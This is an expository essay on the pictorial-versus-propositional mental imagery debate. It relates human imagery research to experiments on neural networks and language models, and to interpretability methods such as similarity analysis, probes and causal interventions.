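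*Mind blindness decoded* (2025), UNSW's own account of this research, describes the results as unconscious images. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, reject that description because the activity does not resemble activity during perception. They seem to be right about format. A picture on the cortical map has to be in the right place, and this activity was in the wrong half of the map. The activity may carry the content of an image without depicting it, so finding imagined content in a mapped area does not establish that the area is using its map.

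Other results for aphantasia don't entirely agree. In *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery*, Cabbai and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without aphantasia. In those with aphantasia, early visual areas carried information about natural sounds, such as a barking dog, when participants only listened, but not when they tried to form an image. By contrast, *Aphantasia: Not the problem of neural representation?*, a conference abstract, reports decoding imagined orientations in four people, three of whom had aphantasia. The tasks differed, and the second study was very small. In both, information could be present in early visual cortex without any experience of an image.

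It is also uncertain what the cells are doing when a scan detects an image. Scans measure the brain's use of energy rather than the electrical impulses, or spikes, that cells use to signal to one another. Koenig-Robert and colleagues point out that nobody has yet recorded spikes from early visual areas in people who are imagining something. During imagery, these areas receive feedback from higher in the visual system, and such feedback mostly adjusts existing activity, often by reducing it. The researchers propose that imagery reshapes the cells' spontaneous activity without making them fire much more.

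Suppose every cell fires five times a second at rest. Seeing a triangle might raise the rate of the cells along its outline to 40, while imagining one might leave those cells at five and lower all the others to four. Total activity would fall, but the triangle would stand out faintly from its surroundings. The proposal is compatible with a depictive format, and it could explain why images are usually less vivid than what we see. But it is a hypothesis, and most of the evidence for it comes from studies of feedback and from the effects of imagery on perception.

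Elsewhere in the brain, spike recordings suggest a more abstract code. Kreiman and colleagues (2000) studied the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, using electrodes that surgeons had implanted in people with severe epilepsy. They found that 88 per cent of the cells kept the same preference, such as for one person's face, whether people were seeing or imagining. A later study found that some such cells also respond to a written name. No part of a name stands for part of a face, so these cells seem to signal who or what someone has in mind rather than how it looks.

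### Whether the debate is over

Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) argued in *The heterogeneity of mental representation* that the evidence had ended the imagery debate. They claimed that people can use at least one format besides the propositional one, a depictive format, and proposed that researchers move on to describing all the formats people use. *Mental Imagery* (Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues, 2015), a review that Kosslyn co-wrote, called visual imagery a depictive representation that works like weak perception. *Reinterpretation in visual imagery is possible without visual cues* (2017) described a general consensus that imagery does not operate only on abstract propositions.

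The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental imagery argues that mental images have an iconic format. A format is iconic if it represents magnitudes by means of magnitudes, and when someone visualises a triangle, cells in the primary visual cortex are active in a roughly triangular pattern. Pylyshyn would accept that a representation is pictorial if it uses distances in the brain to represent distances in the scene, but he denies that the evidence shows people doing this. The evidence would have to show that people use the triangular pattern to answer questions about triangles.

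The same entry expresses more doubt about whether the debate was ever about a well-defined question. It reports a survey in which psychologists and philosophers with vivid imagery tended to favour the pictorial account, while those with weaker imagery tended to favour the propositional one. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that one answer is obvious, though it doesn't make either side wrong.

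Pearson and Kosslyn's claim is plausible in the narrow form they give it. Many people's images share part of a code with vision, in areas that represent edges by their place in the visual field. This is hard to reconcile with Pylyshyn's null hypothesis that imagery uses the same format as all other reasoning. The brain evidence gives much less support to the stronger claim that distances on the cortical map produce the scanning and rotation times. M.X. shows the rotation pattern without reporting an image, and so do people who have never seen. Researchers could test the stronger claim by disrupting one small part of the map while someone imagines an island that covers it. If the claim is right, the person should lose that part of the island and have trouble scanning along routes that cross it, but not along other routes.

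## What the performance of trained networks shows about their representations

Researchers can't change the format of a person's mental images and rerun the experiment, but they can do something close to this with an artificial neural network. Such a network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, or weights, change during training. Researchers can feed it pictures or symbols, remove one of its parts, or keep some weights and retrain the others. If they change one thing and hold everything else constant, any difference in the network's answers comes from that change.

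### Substitutes for response time

A network that classifies images usually sends each one through a fixed number of layers in a single pass. If such a network had 50 layers and compared two cube figures, it would do the same 50 rounds of arithmetic whether the figures were 20° or 160° apart, and a graph of its times against the angle would be flat. Researchers could not tell from the flat line how the network compares the figures, and would have to look at the layers. The network might turn one figure slightly at each layer and leave the result unchanged once the two match, so that small turns finish early in the pass and large ones late. Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, mention a model by Bonnen and colleagues in which reaction times correlate with the layer where the solution appears.

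Other networks run longer on some items than on others. Some repeat an operation until they reach a decision, and researchers can count the repetitions. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly one more pass through the network. Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and the length of that text shows how much computation an item took.

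Neither count measures only the process under study. A model might write 200 tokens for a turn of 60° and 400 for a turn of 120° because it works through the turn in small steps, or because it checks the larger turn twice. The designers of a network that repeats an operation choose how much each repetition does, and a different choice would give a different curve. Anderson made the same complaint about the small steps in theories of human rotation.

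Researchers can also compare a network's errors with people's, even if the network answers in a single pass. Suppose a model and a person each get 80 per cent of trials right. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they will match on 68 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is their agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible above chance, which here is 32 percentage points. If they match on 84 per cent of trials, kappa is 16/32, or 0.5, and they tend to get the same trials wrong.

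### Letters that combine into objects

In 1989, Finke, Pinker and Farah gave people short instructions for combining letters and simple shapes in their minds. In one trial, people had to imagine a capital D, turn it 90° to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella. Finke and colleagues tried to choose figures that nobody could identify before the last step.

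People's knowledge of the letters D and J includes nothing about umbrellas, so they seemed to have built an image and then recognised something new in it, as they might with a drawing. This result helped Kosslyn's side, since Hinton and others had found that people often fail to see new patterns in their images. Finke wrote in 1990 that such tasks were "virtually impossible" without pictorial imagery.

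One can also identify the umbrella by reasoning from statements about the letters' shapes, though. A D has a straight stroke on the left and a curve on the right. A quarter turn to the left moves the curve to the top and the straight stroke to the bottom, where it forms a flat base. A J is a stroke with a hook at its lower end, and here it hangs from the middle of that base. The result is a dome with a hooked stick under it, which fairly describes an umbrella. It was unclear whether any system could do this reliably from verbal instructions, including for figures that were new to it.

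In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave the task to language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They adapted 12 of the original sets of instructions and wrote 48 new ones, which were very unlikely to be in the models' training data. In one new item, two small o's touch side by side, a third sits on top and a v hangs below. Reasonable answers include balloons, a bouquet and ice cream.

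The models received the instructions as text. A hundred people each heard recordings of 15 items and had to imagine the figures without drawing them. Another 376 people rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer fitted a picture of the finished figure. McCarty and Morales combined these ratings with their own. The lowest rating earned one point, so someone with perfect answers to half the items and useless answers to the rest would score 60 per cent of the maximum.

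People averaged 54.7 per cent. Three OpenAI reasoning models scored higher, with GPT-5 at 67.0 per cent, o3-Pro at 66.6 and o3 at 64.1. Claude Opus 4.1 and the smaller o4-mini were close to the human average, while GPT-4.1, which does not write out intermediate reasoning, scored 42.5.

A later version of the paper, retitled *Emergent Mental Imagery*, added Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 3.65 points out of 5, compared with 3.35 for GPT-5 and 2.85 for people. GPT-5's average rose from 2.04 to 3.35 as McCarty and Morales raised the setting that controls how much it reasons, which is like giving people more time to answer. The improvement suggests that GPT-5 needs intermediate steps, but it reveals little about what those steps are like. A curve like Shepard's would require items that differ only in how far a figure has to turn, and a count of the tokens the model writes for each item.

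McCarty and Morales also had o3 generate a picture at each step and use it to find the answer. This should have helped if the task depends on pictures, but o3's score fell to 55.4 per cent. The drop is only weak evidence against a pictorial format, because the image generator may have drawn some figures wrongly. A person relying on someone else's bad sketches might also do worse than one who imagined the figures.

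Both versions lean towards the view that propositional reasoning can support imagery, and they differ mainly in emphasis. The original title claimed evidence for "propositional reasoning-based mental imagery", although the discussion allowed that the models might instead represent spatial relations without representing how objects look. The later version sets out three rival hypotheses about the format and treats the models' training on images as a complication. Its appendix still counts the results as further evidence that imagery may be propositional, and also makes the weaker claim that the task may be a poorer test of pictorial imagery than psychologists had thought.

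The weaker claim is easier to defend. The models received verbal instructions, but so did people, and verbal input does not determine the format of the processing that follows. Other researchers have found that models trained only on text can acquire spatial concepts. The most successful models here were also trained on images, and the companies that make them do not publish their weights or designs. A model's success therefore doesn't establish that it used statements throughout.

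If it did, the task would not require picture-like images, but people might still use them. Anderson's general method for constructing a propositional theory that mimics a pictorial one depended on the pictorial theory, but nobody built the language models to imitate a theory of images.

The human results also weaken the case that the task tests for pictorial representations. People who reported more vivid imagery did no better. The seven who reported the most vivid imagery ranked 18th, 20th, 24th, 77th, 81st, 91st and 94th out of 100. However, a vividness questionnaire measures what people experience, and people with different experiences may still use the same representational format.

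### A rotating network with two formats

Khazoum and colleagues built a network to explain how people rotate Shepard and Metzler's cube figures. They first studied 19 people in virtual reality and excluded four for atypical behaviour. In one condition, people could turn one of the two objects with a thumbstick. The object vanished while it turned, and a ball moving around a ring showed how far it had turned.

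People made an average of only 1.05 turns per trial, each of about 73°. They usually answered once the objects were within 45° of each other, without lining them up exactly. Khazoum and colleagues concluded that people compare descriptions that stay the same across a range of 90°, which they call a quadrant. They also suggested that people can jump from one orientation to another. Cooper's results favour a more gradual process, but her participants were told to imagine a steady rotation, so people may be capable of both.

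The network has three parts. An encoder turns a single picture of an object into a three-dimensional grid of activity, which the program can rotate by moving the activity to new places. A describer reads the grid and lists the nine directions that lead from each cube to the next, such as up, up, right. A comparer compares the two objects' lists and chooses among five outputs: same, mirror image, quarter turn clockwise, quarter turn anticlockwise, and half turn. If it chooses a turn, the program rotates one object's grid by that amount, writes a new list and compares again.

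The network was right 96.1 per cent of the time on objects not used in its training. People were right 91.1 per cent of the time without the thumbstick and 95.3 per cent with it. Khazoum and colleagues used the number of turns as a stand-in for response time. The last column of the table shows the number of turns expected from the width of the quadrants alone.

| Angle between the objects | Network's average number of turns | Expected from 90° quadrants |
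|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.00 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 120° | 1.03 | 1 |
| 180° | 1.03 | 1 |

Two views 60° apart lie in different quadrants, and so need a turn, two times out of three. Views at least 90° apart always lie in different quadrants, and one turn of the right size is enough. The average number of turns should therefore rise steadily up to 90° and then stay level. The response times that Shepard and Metzler measured instead rose in a straight line up to 180°.

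Khazoum and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explain why people are slower at 180° than at 120°. They suggest that the brain may take longer to make larger turns, which would bring back something like Shepard's original explanation. With the thumbstick, people were not much slower at 180° than at 120°, so the network fits that condition better than ordinary mental rotation. The network's errors did not match people's, but people's errors agreed only weakly with one another, so there was little consistent pattern to match.

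The number of turns rises because of the list of directions, which changes at the boundary of a quadrant. The spatial grid contributes nothing to the rise, since the program can rotate it by any angle in one operation. In the imagery debate, people usually took a gradual rise in response time as a sign of a spatial format, but here the symbolic part of the model produces the rise.

Khazoum and colleagues answer "Both!" to the question of whether mental rotation uses symbolic or spatial representations. But they admit that their program could have applied the turns directly to the lists, and that they do not know whether it fully needs the grid. For a quarter turn clockwise, seen from above, a program could change "back" to "right", "right" to "front", "front" to "left" and "left" to "back", and leave "up" and "down" alone. The list starts from the cube nearest the viewer, so if the turn brings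 the other end of the object closer, the program must also reverse the list and every direction in it. This version would take the same number of turns as the one that uses the grid, so counting turns could not distinguish them.

Removing parts of the network reveals more about its representations than measuring its overall accuracy does. Without the grid, the describer could not learn to write correct lists from the pictures. Ordinary image networks trained to judge "same" or "different" were almost perfect on familiar objects but fell to chance on new ones rotated in depth. These failures suggest that a spatial code helps a network of this kind learn from pictures, but they do not show that people need one.

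The network can do the task without rotation. When Khazoum and colleagues trained the comparer to judge "same" or "mirror image" directly from the lists, it was right 97.0 per cent of the time and made no turns at any angle. High accuracy on Shepard and Metzler's task is therefore not evidence of rotation.

Rotation did help when the comparer had one layer instead of three. The smaller comparer scored 96.1 per cent with rotation and 86.2 per cent without it. Rotation may thus let a simple comparison replace a more complicated one. This would give people a reason to rotate objects mentally, whatever the format of their mental representations.

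### Pictures or symbols as input

In *Pixels over Symbols*, Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) relate their work to the imagery debate by asking whether the format of a network's input affects its behaviour. They trained networks on 43 memory tasks and tested people on 12 of them, with 20 people per task. In a simple task, someone sees two objects one after the other and judges whether they match in category, identity or position. Harder tasks interleave two such comparisons, or make the second depend on the outcome of the first.

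Some networks received images of objects on natural backgrounds, converted into numbers by a pretrained image network. Others received a symbolic code for each object's category, identity, position, angle and size. Bai and colleagues measured how closely a network's chance of being right on each trial correlated with how often people were right.

Across five types of network, the correlation was 0.199 higher with images than with symbols (95 per cent confidence interval 0.170 to 0.229), and it was higher in all 18 task conditions. In training checks, the symbol-fed networks could reach accuracies of 93 to 99 per cent, while the image-fed ones reached only 70 to 81. To make the comparison fair, Bai and colleagues used earlier versions of the symbol-fed networks that were about 80 per cent accurate. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a ready-made model, by giving it the images and a written description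 of the task. It was more accurate than people at judging category, identity and position, but the ready-made models as a group matched the pattern of people's answers less closely than most of the image-fed networks did.

The difference could have come from the input or from the way each network had learned to remember and compare. To separate these possibilities, Bai and colleagues took a network trained on symbols and froze its recurrent weights, which carry information from one moment to the next. They then retrained only its input and output layers on images. Its correlation with people was 0.446, almost the same as the 0.452 of a network trained on images throughout. With random recurrent weights, the correlation was only 0.274.

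The reverse swap made little difference. A symbol-fed network with recurrent weights trained on images reached a correlation of 0.138, compared with 0.082 for one trained wholly on symbols and 0.126 for one with random recurrent weights. So the input affected behaviour, but the learned recurrent weights were not the main source of the difference. The retrained output layer also contributed. When Bai and colleagues froze that layer along with the symbol-trained recurrent weights, the network given images reached a correlation of only 0.258.

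Their explanation concerns the distances between the codes. The symbolic identity code has 64 digits, one for each object, and each object's code has a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. The codes for any two objects differ in exactly two digits, so the codes for two cars that look almost alike are as far apart as those for two that look quite different. People confuse some pairs more than others, but nothing in the identity code would lead a network to do the same. In Shepard and Chipman's terms, the image code, unlike the identity code, has something like a second-order isomorphism with how the objects look.

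The two inputs differ in content as well as format, so the result is a weaker test of format than it first appears. The images show backgrounds and details of each object's appearance that the symbols leave out. Nobody could reconstruct the image from the symbols, so the one-to-one translation that Anderson's theorem requires does not exist. A longer list of symbols that recorded the backgrounds and visual similarities might produce the same errors as the images.

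Bai and colleagues tried to rule out two simpler explanations. Giving the symbolic code as many dimensions as the image code lowered the correlation with people from 0.183 to 0.115, and adding noise to imitate uncertain vision lowered it to zero. They could not separate the effect of using images from the effect of the image network's earlier training. When they replaced that network with an untrained one, accuracy fell to 52 per cent on tasks where guessing gives 50. The result may have depended on the similarities the image network had learned from many other pictures.

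### Success without a coherent map

A network can also do well without a consistent representation of what its answers are about. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give a simple example based on Connect 4. In their version, two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, but its move is illegal only if that column is already full. On a board with 1,000 rows, its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions.

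Vafa and colleagues then trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks produced a legal next turn nearly every time and usually found the shortest route between two places. One might conclude that they had learned the street plan, which has 4,580 intersections.

They tested this conclusion using only the networks' outputs. If two routes end at the same corner, a network with a consistent map should accept the same onward journeys after both. If they end at different corners, it should accept some journey from one corner that it rejects from the other. That difference may appear only several turns later, so a test of the next turn alone could miss it. For example, two corners might both allow a turn north, but only one might allow a turn east at the next block.

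The networks did badly on these tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' routes, the map contained streets at impossible angles and streets that passed over others. The networks also became much worse at finding routes when the researchers forced them to take detours. Their outputs preserved many relations between nearby places, but no single map of Manhattan would fit all of those outputs.

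This evidence is more informative than a high score because it comes from cases where a shortcut and a coherent map lead to different answers. Cooper's tests at unexpected orientations served a similar purpose in the study of mental rotation. But passing such tests would still not show the format of the representation, because a table of every intersection and its exits would allow exactly the same journeys as a drawn map.

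A year later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examined what a trained network carries over to a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

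The network's predictions of force were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas to describe them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. Some of these formulas did not include distance. When they used the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found Newton's law every time.

Predicting orbits accurately does not require a representation of force, however. Kepler's ellipses also predict where a planet will be, and Kepler had no theory of gravity. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design. A network can therefore recover the law from the data if its architecture restricts what it can learn.

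In the board game Othello, the missing information is easier to identify. Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict moves and trained them further to reproduce the board. The networks' boards often had discs of the wrong colour or in the wrong place, but the legal moves on these boards frequently matched those on the real ones, so the networks had recovered enough of the position to continue the game.

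Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on small sets of new questions whose answers depended on the board position, and checked whether different games that led to the same position received the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) already trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71. Most of the other types of network scored higher if they had first been trained on Othello, but none came close to 1.

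These tests measure what a network readily uses after a little more training. In Baker and colleagues' terms, a network could carry information about the whole board in a form that the new task did not use. The taxi networks are a reason to take this possibility seriously, because their internal states appeared to encode the current location even though their routes implied an incoherent map.

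## What access to a network's internal states adds

Anyone who has a network's weights can read every number it computes between input and output, while Anderson's psychologists could only guess at the states between a stimulus and a response. This access may not remove the obstacle he described, because networks with the same outputs can have quite different internal states, and several descriptions of what those states do can fit a single network.

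### The same outputs from different hidden states

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and every unit computes a weighted sum. Its output is y = W₂W₁x, where the weights W₁ turn the input x into a hidden state and the weights W₂ turn the hidden state into the output y. If we replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, the output is still W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x, but each hidden state changes from W₁x to AW₁x.

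Suppose both weight matrices are the identity, so that this "plain" network copies its input. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are √2 (about 1.41) apart. Choosing A = diag(10, 1) multiplies the first hidden unit by 10. In this "stretched" network, the hidden states are (10, 0) and (0, 1), which are √101 (about 10.05) apart. The output weights divide the first unit by 10, so the outputs stay the same.

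A can also mix the two units. In a third, "mixed" network, the first hidden unit holds the sum of the inputs and the second holds a tenth of their difference. The hidden states for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The output weights recover the first input as half the first unit plus five times the second, and the second input as half the first unit minus five times the second.

| Pair of inputs | Hidden distance, plain | Hidden distance, stretched | Hidden distance, mixed |
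|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 10.05 | 0.20 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1.00 | 10.00 | 1.00 |

The pair that is furthest apart in the plain network is closest together in the mixed one, although the two networks give the same answer to every input.

This is Anderson's mimicry construction with A in place of his translation f, but here the translation takes no extra time, because A merges into the weights and AW₁ is the same size as W₁. All three networks do the same number of multiplications, so we could not distinguish them by response time either.

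Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full range of this freedom for two-layer linear networks, which compute only weighted sums. For one network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy, they found weights that keep the outputs correct while the items' hidden states, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. They then changed the hidden activity of a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, turning its activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the label it gave to any training image.

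### Comparing systems by their distances

Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis in 2008, applying Shepard and Chipman's comparison of similarity rankings to recorded activity. Suppose that for each of 50 images, a brain scan gives 500 measurements and a network layer gives 4,000 numbers. Nobody knows which measurement corresponds to which unit. But researchers can compute the distance between every pair of images within each system, which gives two tables of 1,225 distances, and then correlate the tables.

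A high correlation is evidence of a second-order isomorphism between the two systems. We can't tell from it what the individual units do, because rotating all the hidden states together changes the units' activity but leaves every distance the same. The distances also don't depend on how the network turns hidden states into outputs. If we swapped the plain network's two sets of output weights, it would output (0, 1) for the input (1, 0), but its table of distances would stay the same.

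It can also miss that two systems compute the same thing. The distances in the stretched network correlate at only 0.50 with those in the plain one, and the mixed network's distances correlate at −1. Three distances are too few for a serious comparison, but Braun and colleagues found the same problem in larger simulations. They changed the weights of linear networks in many small random steps that left the outputs on the training data unchanged. With no further restriction on the weights, the correlations between similarity tables rose and fell unpredictably, whether the networks compared had the same function or different ones.

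A related method tests how well a weighted sum of one system's activity predicts the activity of another. In the same simulations, success depended more on the kind of weights than on whether the two networks had the same function. Hidden layers that also carried irrelevant parts of the input predicted even networks with a different function well, because those layers contained more information.

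Braun and colleagues also found a condition under which the similarity table is informative. Suppose small random noise disturbs the weights. In the stretched network, an output weight of 0.1 multiplies a hidden value of 10, so if that weight is off by 0.01, the output is off by 0.1, ten times as much as in the plain network. When the noise is equally strong in both layers, the part of the expected error that depends on the choice of weights is proportional to the sum of the squared hidden values and the squared output weights. For the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), this sum is 4 in the plain network, about 53 in the mixed one and about 102 in the stretched one.

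No choice of A brings the sum below 4, and only rotations and reflections keep it at 4. More generally, Braun and colleagues proved that the linear networks least sensitive to such noise on a given task all have the same similarity table. If brains and trained networks have to tolerate errors in their connections, similar tables would be a sign of similar function. Having to tolerate noise in the input doesn't force networks to have the same table, and neither does having to perform well on new data. Braun and colleagues therefore treat the link between function and representation as something researchers have to justify in each case.

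Distances can also matter because a system may use them to choose its answers. Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, trained four types of network to recognise 35 rules, such as "all three panels contain the same shape", and then tested the networks on pairs of rules absent from training. A network saw a sample row of panels and two other rows, and its answer was the row whose hidden state was closer to the sample's.

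All four types had learned the training rules, but they made different errors on the new ones. A formula based on geometric properties of the hidden states, such as the distance between the rules' clusters relative to their spread, closely predicted these errors. On the same set of puzzles, the most accurate type got 26.8 per cent wrong and people got 27.0 per cent wrong. People also took longer on the pairs of rules that were harder for this network, with a correlation of 0.90 across 13 pairs.

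Distances between hidden states predict the errors here because the procedure for choosing an answer compares those distances. Stretching the hidden states would change some answers, since no later weights would undo this. The imagery debate also raised the question of whether any process uses the distances on the map in visual cortex. If none does, those distances don't matter to imagery.

### Reading a state and changing it

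A probe is a small program that researchers train to read some property of the input from a network's internal states, much as they decode brain scans to identify what someone is imagining. Most probes compute only a weighted sum. A more powerful probe might compute the property on its own or memorise the right answers, and researchers have never agreed on how powerful a probe should be allowed to be.

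A successful probe shows that a network's internal states contain information in a format the probe can read, but not that the network uses it. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a rat's brain might contain easily readable details about the texture of a maze's walls even though the rat only needs to find food.

It is easy to build a network that doesn't use some of the information a probe can read from it. For example, we could add a third hidden unit to the plain network that copies the colour of the ink used to write the input and has outgoing weights of zero. A probe would read the colour perfectly, but the colour could not affect any answer. A causal intervention would show this, because changing the unit's value would not change the outputs.

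Interventions can also distinguish networks that give the same answers, which experiments limited to ordinary inputs and outputs cannot do. If the plain network receives the input (1, 0) but its second hidden unit is set to the value it has for (0, 1), that unit changes from 0 to 1 and the output becomes (1, 1). In the mixed network, the same swap changes the second unit from 0.1 to −0.1, and the output becomes (0, 1), as if the whole input had changed. Swapping the first unit instead has no effect on the mixed network, because that unit is 1 for both inputs.

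A single unit may be the wrong thing to swap, however. A researcher who knew A could translate the mixed network's hidden state into the plain network's terms, swap one number there, and translate the result back. The two networks behave identically under this intervention, so whether the mixed network stores its two inputs separately depends on which translations a researcher allows.

### Translations without limits

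Researchers use such translations to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. One common test uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for the task records whether the giver was the first or second person mentioned, then names the other. If the network works this way, replacing its record with one from a sentence in which the first person is the giver should change the answer to "Kristi".

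The record may be spread over many units, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that turns the hidden state into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for the order. They swap those numbers between two sentences, convert the result back into a hidden state, and let the network finish. They measure success by the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

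Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, such a map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every possible answer has a hidden state at each layer that produces it. They also assume that one can list the possible inputs, and that the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

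These assumptions make the result less surprising. If every sentence produces a different hidden state, a map can identify the sentence from that state and assign whatever value the algorithm would have computed from it. After a swap, the map only has to choose a hidden state that leads to the required answer. The map itself computes the algorithm, so the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

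The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in the experiments flexible maps also succeeded when it couldn't. Sutter and colleagues tested language models of several sizes, and only the larger ones had learned to complete the sentences about giving. With a flexible map, they reached 100 per cent even on models with random weights. In the largest model, a flexible map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model started to get the task right only after about 3,000 steps. Maps limited to rotations and reflections came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

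The map plays much the same role as Anderson's f, since both are reversible and can make two quite different systems correspond. In Anderson's construction, the extra computation happens in the mimic's process, which contains the original process. Here the network stays fixed and the extra computation happens in the map used to interpret it, so an unrestricted map can likewise contain the algorithm that researchers appear to find in the network.

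An obvious reply is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones, because a unit in the next layer typically starts by taking a weighted sum and so can use anything that a weighted sum can extract. But several studies have found that networks encode some properties in ways that a linear map would miss.

The type of linear map also matters. In the mixed network, the hidden states for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only about 11° apart. The maps that Sutter and colleagues call linear can rotate or reflect these states but not stretch them, so they could not separate the two inputs into independent numbers. A linear map that can also stretch the states would separate the inputs exactly.

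Another possible restriction is that a map should work on cases it was not trained on. This would rule out maps that only memorise the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it mostly failed. This restriction seems the best of those proposed, because it tests the map itself and assumes nothing in advance about how networks encode information. However, a map might also fail on new names because it was trained on too few examples, and a map that succeeded could still have learned to do some of the network's computation.

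Sutter and colleagues thought it natural to favour linear maps because their success tracked the model's progress in training. They admitted that they could not justify this intuition formally, and that even linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did. They recommended deciding case by case how to restrict the maps.

### Several explanations of one network

The problem has sources other than flexible maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Its main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "only the first is 1, or only the second is". These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so one might expect to learn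 which one the network uses by looking inside it.

They deleted parts of the network and checked whether the remainder, called a circuit, still worked on its own. They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. They then tried to label each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", in a way that agreed with its activity. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent labellings each.

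They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of units that responded to swaps exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm. Of the many other networks they tested, fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The median number of labelled circuits per network rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five.

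The task may explain part of this. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so a unit's activity falls into at most four groups, apart from a little added noise, and many labels will fit. Richer inputs would give a researcher more chances to rule labels out. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

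Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations that fit it, at least up to four gates. Pylyshyn's demand for a fixed architecture would limit psychological models in a similar way. However, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and show that any part it leaves out has no effect.

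They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict the effect of a change can use any explanation that predicts it correctly. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Accepting any explanation that predicts correctly is reasonable for controlling a network, but it doesn't help settle what the representation is like, which was the question that divided Kosslyn and Pylyshyn.

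### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce nearly identical outputs but whose internal organisation looks completely different. The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by taking the position of each point and outputting its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. The activity of each hidden unit also forms a picture, which makes the network unusually easy to inspect.

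One Picbreeder network draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network of the same shape to draw the same skull, starting from random weights and using gradient descent, which changes the weights gradually to reduce error. In the Picbreeder network, the pictures produced by the hidden units are symmetrical from an early layer, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, these pictures are an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the output.

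They also changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing certain weights gradually opened the mouth or closed one eye, while in the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the first organisation "unified" and "factored", because a single mechanism handles each regularity and separate mechanisms handle independent features. They call the second "fractured" and "entangled". *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the contrast in causal terms, as the possibility that two representations match in everything one observes but respond differently to an intervention.

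The mixed network's hidden units look muddled only because A has combined two simple quantities, which the right translation recovers. The patchwork might likewise be a combination of tidy pictures. Kumar and colleagues addressed this objection by looking at other combinations of the units and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull still broke up, while the Picbreeder skull varied in recognisable ways. This makes that explanation less likely, although they judged the results mostly by eye and on only a few pictures. People had also chosen the Picbreeder networks over many generations, and may have favoured those that produced attractive variations.

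Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured too. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that better training might hide a fracture without repairing it. The skull shows that this is possible, but their reply also means that success on such tests could never count against their hypothesis.

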